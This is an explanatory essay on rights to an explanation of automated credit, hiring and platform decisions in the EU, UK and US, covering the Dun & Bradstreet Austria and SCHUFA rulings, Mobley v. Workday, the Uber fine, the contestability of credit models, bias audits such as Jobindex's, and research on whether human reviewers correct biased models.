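A lender can keep complete records of a decision and still tell the refused applicant almost nothing about it. An applicant's right to an explanation depends on where she lives, what she applied for and, under some laws, whether a human took a real part in the decision. The European Union gives people the broadest right to an explanation, though they usually have to ask for it. American lenders have to give reasons when they refuse credit, but no general federal law requires employers to give reasons when they reject job applicants.

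### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European ruling is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness too low.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The agency challenged the order on grounds of trade secrecy and lost in October 2019. It had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and after losing it told her nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the judgment, decided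 that the agency had already done enough.

CK went to court again. The Vienna court noticed that the information the agency had disclosed, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, but the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. Even a clear explanation of the disclosed information would not have explained the refusal.

The court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted other people's scores from the six months before and after CK's, all produced by the same calculation rule, so that CK could check the agency's account. If those scores had shown 20 people with the same values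 as CK on every factor, all rated as good risks, it would have meant that the agency had either not used the disclosed formula on her or used different facts.

### What "actually applied" requires

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required. The Court of Justice ruled that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. It reasoned that people cannot properly use their right to contest automated decisions unless they understand the reasons for them.

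The explanation also has to be concise and intelligible. Handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet that standard. A company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

The Court suggested that the Vienna judges could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. In such a counterfactual explanation, the lender might tell the loan applicant that it would have approved her if she had lived at her address for five years. A formula as short as version 1 of the loan model might also be simple enough to send her. The Court did not specify which counterfactual a company should choose, so the lender could pick whichever true one suited it best.

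### Can the person check the answer?

The Vienna court had also asked whether information is meaningful only if the person can check whether it is true. The Court of Justice did not adopt that test, but it gave CK several ways to check the information in part. Under the general right of access to personal data, she could see the data the agency had used and correct any errors. That right could also give her the actual credit profile if the agency had withheld it. If that profile differed from the result the agency had disclosed to her, the agency had to explain the difference.

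The ruling does not expressly give her the expert's twelve months of scores. Other people's scores are their personal data, and the agency might call its formula a trade secret. In either case, the agency must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much she may see. Austrian law had generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

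A judge could therefore test the agency's account against other people's scores even if CK never saw them. This would protect the agency's secrets and those people's privacy, but CK would have to trust a check that she could not repeat.

The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute, as its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Austrian court applied the Court's ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

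### If the model has changed since

The judgment does not deal with models that have changed since the decision, so what follows is an inference from its wording. If the applicant can demand an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", the lender has to explain the version of the model that assessed her. A letter based on version 2 of the loan model would give the missed payment as the main reason, instead of her short time at the address. It would describe a procedure the lender never applied to her, much as CK's favourable score described a result that had not led to the refusal.

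The Vienna expert's request fits this reading because it covered only scores calculated with the same rule. A lender that retrained its model every month would have about one month of comparable scores instead of twelve.

It is less clear whether the lender must keep old versions of its model. Complexity does not excuse a company from explaining a decision, so deleting the model presumably doesn't either. But the judgment sets no retention period, and no court can make a company run a model that no longer exists. A regulator could fine the lender for failing to explain, and the applicant would still not learn the reason for the decision. A dispute can also outlast the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs, which will be six months. More than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the Court of Justice's ruling.

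### When one company scores and another decides

CK pursued the credit agency, although the phone company had turned her down. An earlier judgment, of 7 December 2023, about the German credit bureau SCHUFA explains why she could. The GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions.

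The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it, in the phrase Rijo quotes. Otherwise, applicants might have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because the bank that makes the decision may not know how the bureau calculated the score, and the bureau, which does know, could say that it had decided nothing.

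The ruling leaves uncertain how heavily a bank must rely on a score for the score to count as the decision. It also applies less clearly when a bank calculates the score itself and a member of its staff then makes a considered decision. A court might still treat that score as the decision, but the case for doing so is weaker because no second company holds information that the applicant would otherwise be unable to get.

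Lower courts have started to demand more detail about individual scores. In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated particular scores, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

If the woman who asked for £8,000 lives in Britain, different rules apply. Since 5 February 2026, British law has permitted significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, unless they involve sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The safeguards include giving the person information about the decision and a chance to contest it. British courts may take the CK judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

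### European rights that cover human decisions too

Two newer EU rules apply even when a decision is not fully automated. One is the revised consumer credit directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. It covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision (Górski 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*). They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision.

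The directive also limits lenders to assessing people on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Under that rule, a lender would find it hard to defend a score that gave weight to a customer's sex.

The directive excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000, and it does not cover decisions about jobs or welfare benefits. It would probably not have helped CK, because an ordinary phone contract is a continuing service, not a loan. It also does not expressly require lenders to keep the model version they used.

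Article 86 of the AI Act applies more widely in other fields. It covers decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of output from a high-risk system, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job candidate could use this right even if a manager had read her application. Article 86 may add little for loans, because it does not apply where other EU law already provides the right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring at all.

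It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An amendment adopted that summer, the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since August.

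But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For hiring, education and credit assessment, those rules start on 2 December 2027. The amendment also exempts high-risk systems already in use by then from the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A rejected candidate would therefore probably struggle to enforce Article 86 before December 2027, though a court could read these provisions differently.

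Older systems could stay outside the Act for much longer. Suppose an employer installs a screening tool in 2026 and retrains it every month on the same kinds of data. If retraining does not count as a significant change in design, the tool could still be exempt after a hundred versions. But systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

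American lenders must explain refusals whether a person or a program made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. It cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

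The official commentary on the regulation requires the lender to give its actual reasons, even if the applicant would not see how they relate to creditworthiness. When a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must come from factors that the system scored. The short deadline also reduces the problem of models changing over time, because the lender will often still be using the version that produced the refusal when it writes the letter.

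The commentary allows the lender to choose the reasons in more than one way. The lender may compare the applicant, factor by factor, with the average of all applicants or of those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose people who only just pass under version 1 of the loan model on average earn £40,000 and have lived at their address for two years, and half of them have missed one payment. Their average score is 8.5, compared with the refused applicant's 4.

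| Factor | Points she is behind the average applicant | Points she is behind applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 2 |
| Missed payment | 3 | 1.5 |
| Time at address | 4 | 1 |

Her main shortfall is her time at the address in the first comparison and her income in the second. With three factors, the lender could list them all. But the commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so with 20 factors, the choice of comparison could determine which ones the lender tells her about.

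The lender also does not have to explain how a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without adding that she had moved too recently. A European applicant who receives a counterfactual learns more, because it shows what would have changed the decision.

A separate US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, might have helped someone in CK's position more directly. Under it, a company that turns a consumer down because of a credit report has to disclose any credit score it used. A phone company could not satisfy this duty by disclosing a favourable score that had played no part in its decision.

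### Rejected by software for a job

A rejected job applicant in the United States has no general federal right to an explanation. If she suspects discrimination, she may have to sue and use *discovery*, the stage when each side can demand evidence from the other. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, shows how slow this can be.

Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. He sued in 2023, and others have since joined him. The claims that have survived motions to dismiss include discrimination by race, sex, age and disability, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. No ruling so far has established that the software discriminated.

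Workday argued that it could not be liable because it was not the applicants' prospective employer. The court found it plausible that Workday was the employers' *agent*, because they may have delegated to it their usual task of rejecting and advancing candidates. The law firm Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* attributes this ruling largely to how automated Workday's AI was and how much authority it had to make decisions. A software company may therefore have a better defence if its customers' staff make the decisions themselves.

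On 16 May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a preliminary collective action, so other applicants can learn of the case and join. Workday replied that the ruling "relies on allegations, not evidence" (People of Color in Tech, 2026). The company has also argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over a neutral practice that harms older people more, according to HR Dive.

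The applicants had to ask the judge even to learn which employers were involved. In July 2025 she ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on AI features from HiredScore, a company it bought after the case began. In May 2026 the applicants were still seeking information, Law360 reported. On 27 May the judge suggested that Workday was wrong to argue that California's civil rights law did not apply, and told both sides to address the point at a hearing. The court has rejected most of Workday's attempt to dismiss parts of the third amended complaint, according to the law firm Duane Morris.

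Some states require employers to tell people about the software before any lawsuit. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as recruitment and promotion. The same law forbids them to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Under an older Illinois law, an employer that wants AI to analyse a recorded video interview must first explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it assesses, and get the applicant's consent.

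Under both laws, a rejected candidate may learn that an employer used AI but not why it turned her down. California has adopted broader rules on automated decisions, but companies do not have to comply until January 2027.

### A human who only presses the button

The right that CK used is strongest when no human takes part in the decision. The GDPR requires meaningful information "at least" about solely automated decisions, so it can be argued that other decisions are covered too, but the Court's reasoning rests on the right to contest solely automated ones. A company could therefore try to escape the duty by having an employee approve each result. Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines, this does not work if the employee merely confirms the software's result.

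| Rule | If a person merely confirms the result | If a person genuinely weighs it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR right to an explanation | Applies, but the applicant may have trouble proving that the review was nominal | May not apply, unless the company drew strongly on a score |
| EU consumer credit directive | Applies | Applies |
| Article 86 of the AI Act, once usable | Applies | Applies if the system's output was a basis for the decision |
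| US duty to give reasons for refusing credit | Applies | Applies |
| Illinois duty to give notice of AI in employment | Applies | Applies |

In a case brought by Uber drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in April 2023 that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in removing certain drivers for alleged fraud. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automatic deactivations between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber's systems had suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings and permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

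The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention". Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said in its statement that a human being should have looked at the decisions first. Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company called the fine disproportionate and said that its policies include human reviews. Even if the fine survives the appeal, it will not in itself give any driver an explanation or replace lost earnings.

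A decision made with no human involvement is easier to identify than one a human reviewed only superficially. In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch authority proposed that reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must do so when warranted, PPC Land reported. The European Commission has proposed rewriting the GDPR's rule as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. Under that proposal, the fact that a human could have made a decision would not stop a company from automating it.

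The company usually holds the evidence that a human review was only nominal. If a loan officer confirms all 400 refusals that a model recommends during an eight-hour day, she spends an average of at most 72 seconds on each. The bank's records could show this and how often she has overruled the model, but an applicant sees only their own letter, which may truthfully say that a member of staff reviewed the decision.

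## How can a biased decision be found and corrected when its explanation falls short?

An applicant who wants a refusal reversed has to show that it was wrong, and an explanation of how the model reached it may not help her do that. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contestability. Recourse means treating the refusal as correct and aiming for a better decision next time, while contestability means treating it as a possible mistake and looking at the evidence that could overturn it. A lender that tells her to stay at her address for four more years is offering recourse. If she proves that she had already lived there for five years, she is contesting the decision.

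Freiesleben and colleagues define four levels of error. The table starts with the one that gives her the strongest case.

| Level | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The decision does not match the fact the lender cares about | The lender refuses someone who would have repaid |
| Epistemic | The decision does not match what the person's features justify | 90 per cent of people with her features repay, the threshold is 85 per cent, and the lender refuses her |
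| Somewhere contestable | The model makes a wrong decision about someone similar | It accepts a similar applicant whom it should refuse |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is wrong for someone similar | It estimates a 95 per cent chance of repayment when the true chance is 90 |

An applicant at either of the lower two levels has found a fault in the model, but the decision about her may still be right.

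### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a large decision tree on German loan records. It refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make anyone a safer borrower, so the model was probably wrong about one of the two requests. The counterfactual does not show which. If the lender maintains that it would lend 1,382 marks, it can hardly defend refusing 1,344, but it could reply that the larger loan would have been the mistake.

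They prove that three common explanation methods have this limit, even when a person's intuitions about what is reasonable are correct. Suppose each applicant has a single feature between 0 and 1, which equals their true chance of repaying, and the lender should accept anyone above 0.5. The lender's faulty model estimates that chance as twice the feature up to 0.5, and as 2 minus twice the feature above that, so its estimates rise from 0 to 1 and then fall back to 0.

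- **Counterfactuals.** The model refuses an applicant at 0.24, whom it scores at 0.48, and accepts one at 0.26, whom it scores at 0.52. Two such similar people should get the same answer, but the mistake is the acceptance.
- **LIME.** Near an applicant at 0.6, the model's estimate falls as the feature rises, and LIME correctly reports this. The true chance of repayment is rising, so the estimates are wrong. But the model accepts everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, and it should.
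- **Anchors.** This method looks for conditions that almost guarantee the same decision. For an applicant at 0.55, it could report that the model accepts everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. That range includes people the lender should refuse, but the applicant at 0.55 is not one of them.

Intuitions can also be wrong. A lender may have to treat otherwise similar applicants aged 17 and 18 differently because only the older one can legally take out the loan. Since most models make errors somewhere, a strange explanation justifies investigating a decision but is not enough to reverse it.

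### Three grounds for reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards: disagreement between equally good models, incorrect data and overlooked evidence.

Disagreement between models is the weakest of these. Suppose a lender trains 100 equally good models, and 30 accept an applicant while 70 refuse her. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a lender that picked one arbitrarily ran at least a 30 per cent risk of getting her case wrong. This minimum can never exceed 50 per cent, and the majority may be right, so the lender could reasonably agree to review her case without agreeing to reverse the decision. Agreement between models does not prove fairness either, because a hundred models trained on the decisions of managers who held women to a higher standard could all reject the same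 suitable woman.

An applicant has a much stronger case when the data are incorrect. Suppose a man earns £40,000, has lived at his address for two years and has one missed payment on file. Version 1 of the loan model gives him 8 − 3 + 2 = 7 points, one short of approval. If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, he should have had 10 points, enough for approval. Once he proves the mix-up, the lender can defend its refusal only by questioning its own model.

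To find such errors, people need to see the data the lender used. Freiesleben and colleagues would also give them *what-if access*, which lets them try a limited number of alternative inputs. The lender would have to run these inputs through the version of the model that made the decision. This would expose the formula of a simple model, and the lender might object to that. If the tool shows scores, four well-chosen queries are enough to work out version 1. Showing only approvals and refusals would reveal less.

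Overlooked evidence consists of facts the model never considered. A student flagged for cheating by software might produce early drafts and handwritten notes. A loan applicant might point to her savings, which version 1 does not use. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that, when predictions are ideal, using more evidence does not increase the number of wrong decisions on average.

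That result holds when the threshold is 0.5, but it can fail at other thresholds. Suppose a lender with a threshold of 0.85 gives 100 applicants a score of 0.86. It accepts them all, and 14 default. Extra evidence then divides them into 50 with a score of 0.88 and 50 with 0.84. The lender accepts the first group, of whom 6 default, and refuses the second, of whom 42 would have repaid. It now makes 48 mistakes instead of 14. The lender still gains slightly, because a threshold of 0.85 implies that one default costs it as much as nearly six lost customers.

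So a lender has its own reason to consider new evidence, though it need not believe everything it receives. Applicants will send only what helps them, and the lender may have no records showing how much savings affect repayment. Someone has to judge the evidence, and applicants with more time and better paperwork will find it easier to supply.

All three grounds concern whether the lender met its own aims. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside the objection that an aim, or the data behind it, may be unjust.

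### Why one decision rarely reveals a bias

Babic and Cohen imagine a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and explains each time that the defendant showed no remorse. Lack of remorse may be a legitimate reason, so each sentence looks acceptable on its own. The discrimination becomes visible only when someone notices that the judge never uses this reason against White defendants.

A person who reviews one refusal faces the same difficulty. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that judging whether a decision is biased requires knowing what the unbiased outcome would have been. A reviewer at the imaginary company would see a woman with a middling interview mark and a plausible reason to reject her. To spot the double standard, the reviewer would need to know how the company treated men with the same mark. This comparison is unnecessary in some cases, such as when a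 formula openly subtracts points for being a woman.

### Auditing groups

An audit makes these comparisons across many decisions. It has three main parts:

1. Compare selection rates between groups and, where the true outcomes are known, error rates.
2. Give the system matched pairs of applications that differ only in a name or another sign of group membership, and count how often the decision changes.
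3. Repeat both tests after every update, and at regular intervals between updates.

The first two tests catch different faults. Changing only the names would not expose the bias in the company's career-break model, but comparing selection rates would. However, a gap in selection rates may come from differences between the applicants, which matched pairs rule out.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) audited recruitment at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. Since 2023, a model has also recommended 100 candidates for each job, and recruiters can use or ignore these recommendations. The audit covered 58,765 jobs over 27 months. In the table, a ratio of 1 means that women and men in the database had the same chance of selection.

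| Who selected the candidates | Women's selection rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who ignored the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations, then searched | 0.854 |

The figure for the model alone is hypothetical, calculated as if Jobindex had automatically contacted the people at the top of each list. The comparison between the two groups of recruiters is also uncertain, because recruiters chose which jobs to use the recommendations for. Kaya works for Jobindex.

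The ratios could fall below 1 without any bias if Jobindex had more vacancies in fields where most candidates are men. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since women were under-represented among the people contacted in 74 of 87 job categories. The audit could not compare error rates because Jobindex does not know which candidates the employers hired.

The ratio for the model's top recommendations rose by about 0.002 a month, or 0.05 over the whole period, although Jobindex never retrained the model. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the mix of people in the database had changed. Auditing the model only after updates would have missed the rise.

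### How many cases does an audit need?

Detecting a small gap requires a large sample. The table uses standard formulas for a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

| What the auditor compares | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| Selection rates of 50% and 45%, groups of equal size | About 1,560 people in each group |
| Selection rates of 50% and 48%, groups of equal size | About 9,800 people in each group |
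| Selection rates of 50% and 45%, minority a tenth of applicants | About 8,600 people in all |
| Matched pairs, where 6% of decisions change in favour of one group and 1% in favour of the other | About 220 pairs |

A lender with 1,000 applicants a month, a tenth of them from a minority, would need almost nine months to detect a gap of five percentage points. If the lender retrained its model every month, it would replace each version long before it had enough decisions to judge that version. It could instead run every new version on the same large set of stored applications. It could also add matched pairs of applications, which need a smaller sample because each application is compared with its match.

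To check for bias, auditors also need to know who belongs to which group. In September 2021 Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender, and it hid names and photographs from search results so that recruiters could not take them into account. Kaya and Bogers therefore had to infer the missing genders from first names, using about 600,000 names of people who had stated their gender. In tests the method could classify 94.5 per cent of people and was almost always right about them. The audit's main trends were the same when they used only people who had stated their gender.

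Names are a less reliable guide to ethnicity, and mistakes tend to make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a lender accepts 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 50 per cent from another group of the same size. If an auditor puts a random tenth of each group in the wrong one, the measured rates will be 59 and 51 per cent, so the measured gap will be eight points instead of ten. A company can avoid this by collecting data on ethnicity separately, giving auditors access to it and keeping it from the people and models that make decisions.

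### Simple models, justifications or tests?

Critics who consider post hoc explanations unreliable disagree about what should replace them. Babic and Cohen would make understandable models the default and require evidence before anyone used an opaque one. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that when many models predict equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. On the Broward County data, a three-rule model was as accurate as COMPAS. With such a model, an applicant could see what counted against her and work out whether correcting an error would change the result.

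The main objection to requiring simple models is that they may be less accurate. A developer restricted to them can at best match one who can use any model, and may do worse, especially with images or genetic data. Even a simple rule is of little use to an applicant if it has 10,000 inputs. Babic and Cohen therefore reject a general ban on opaque models, but they would accept some loss of accuracy in criminal justice and in allocating donor organs. A model that people can understand may still be unfair, as Amsterdam's Smart Check was.

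Górski thinks that even an accurate technical explanation gives a bank's customer too little to challenge a decision. A judge has to explain a ruling by setting out the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them. The judge doesn't have to describe the brain activity behind the ruling, but cannot just write that an expert witness decided the matter. Górski would hold a bank that relies on a credit score to a similar standard. In his own research, lawyers were unsure how to interpret texts in which software had marked the most influential passages.

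A bank might give a respectable reason that had nothing to do with its decision. Babic and Cohen illustrate this with two navy pilots, one flying behind the other. The leader slows down because of thick cloud but says that the gap between the planes had grown too wide. Either would be a good reason to slow down, but the pilot behind needs to know the true one to avoid a collision the next time they meet cloud. Babic and Cohen accept that judges may not know their own motives, but they see no need to excuse models in the same way, since developers can build models whose reasons people can inspect.

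This objection applies less to Górski's proposal than it first appears, because he wants a justification as well as a technical explanation. A justification also gives auditors a claim to check. If a bank says it refused someone because it requires two years at the same address, auditors can look for people it accepted after only one year.

Another option is to stop explaining individual decisions and rely on testing and oversight. Babic and Cohen do not go this far, although their criticism of post hoc explanations gives it some support. Audits can find biases that no single explanation would reveal, and they work on models that nobody understands. But an audit would not help the man with someone else's missed payment on his file. His case would hardly affect the average for any group, and he could not find the mistake without seeing his data.

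One can also argue that respect and due process require an explanation, whether or not it changes the result. A patient who is denied a transplant may want to know whether age, income or religion counted, and whether anyone is to blame. Only a true explanation can meet that need. Babic and Cohen compare post hoc methods to a court clerk who notices that everyone granted parole one morning had earned a school diploma in prison, and tells a prisoner who was refused that the diploma was the reason. They call such an explanation "a kind of moral sedative". The clerk would be more honest if he admitted that he did not know the judge's reason.

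Due process therefore depends less on lenders sending applicants lists of "most important factors" than on lenders showing them their data, answering their what-if questions with the right version of the model, and letting them appeal to someone who can change the decision.

### Do human reviewers correct biased outputs?

How well a right of appeal works depends on the person who hears the appeal. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, European Commission researchers Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would resist a biased model. They asked 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some had advice from a model that used sex and nationality, some had advice from a model that ignored both, and the rest had no advice.

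The researchers told people using the biased model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. These participants still followed its advice as often as others followed the fairer model's. Participants had favoured women when they had no advice, but favoured men when they used the biased model. The fairer model removed the bias by sex but not by nationality.

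Even when the model graded one applicant much higher, participants chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, so blind obedience does not explain this result. They tended to depart from the advice in favour of the kinds of applicant they preferred. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 participants relied much more on a racially biased model, following its recommendations on CVs up to 90 per cent of the time. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the Commission's study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

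Studies of people doing their ordinary jobs are more encouraging. *Better Together?* (2025) examined how child protection staff decided which reports to investigate. Staff who had an algorithm's advice produced smaller disparities by race, sex and social class than the algorithm would have produced alone, by the researchers' estimate. They also did better than staff without the advice. At Jobindex, the people recruiters contacted from the model's list had a ratio of 0.791, compared with 0.699 for the model's top recommendations.

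The difference may come from what the reviewers knew. In the Commission's experiment, reviewers saw only the facts the model had used, so they had little basis for correcting it. Jobindex's recruiters could open a candidate's full CV and run their own searches. An appeal is more likely to help, then, if the reviewer can consider evidence the model did not have.

Reviewers can also introduce bias when they overrule a system. *Man and machine* (2026) cites research by Stevenson and Doleac in which race helped predict when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice, with longer sentences for Black defendants. Reviewers may also fail to step in when a system is wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites Sele and Chugunova's finding that people monitoring a system were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

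Participants in the Commission's study asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the model. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regular checks of the final decisions, so an audit should cover the reviewers as well as the model. If loan officers overturn 12 per cent of the model's refusals for men and 6 per cent for women, their reviews may be adding bias even if the model treats both groups alike.

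### Preventing bias in the design

Friedman and Nissenbaum wanted designers to deal with bias before it affected anyone. To prevent preexisting bias, they advised designers to examine a system's specifications, learn about the relevant prejudices in society and test the system with the range of people who would use it. These steps would expose a client's instruction to mark down an ethnic group. They are less certain to work when a model learns from past decisions, because the specification may be only "predict who will be hired". A designer would have to ask how the managers had made those decisions, and user tests would not show which suitable women the model rejected.

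To counter technical bias, they advised designers to imagine the algorithm and the screen in actual use. For example, an alphabetical list makes names easier to find, but a random order gives everyone a fairer chance of being seen. That advice still works well for queues and displays. A designer who imagines a health programme in use might also ask whether costs are a good measure of illness, but would need data on patients' health to measure the resulting bias.

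Emergent bias is the hardest to design against. Friedman and Nissenbaum suggested that designers anticipate the likely settings, state where a system should not be used, and take responsibility for correcting it if circumstances change. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali offer a more systematic way to anticipate problems. They describe a particular bias in a short scenario, such as a hiring tool trained on too few people from some groups, and ask people and a language model what harm it could do to those involved. This can broaden a designer's view early, when the system is still easy to change. However, the method collects opinions about possible harms and does not measure whether they occur.

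Tantalaki and colleagues also warn that technical corrections such as reweighting cannot guarantee a harmless result. A statement of intended uses would not have caught the change at Jobindex either, where the model was still used for its intended purpose while the people in the database changed. Designers can take the responsibility Friedman and Nissenbaum gave them only if someone keeps measuring the results after release, because rejected applicants seldom know how the system has treated others like them.
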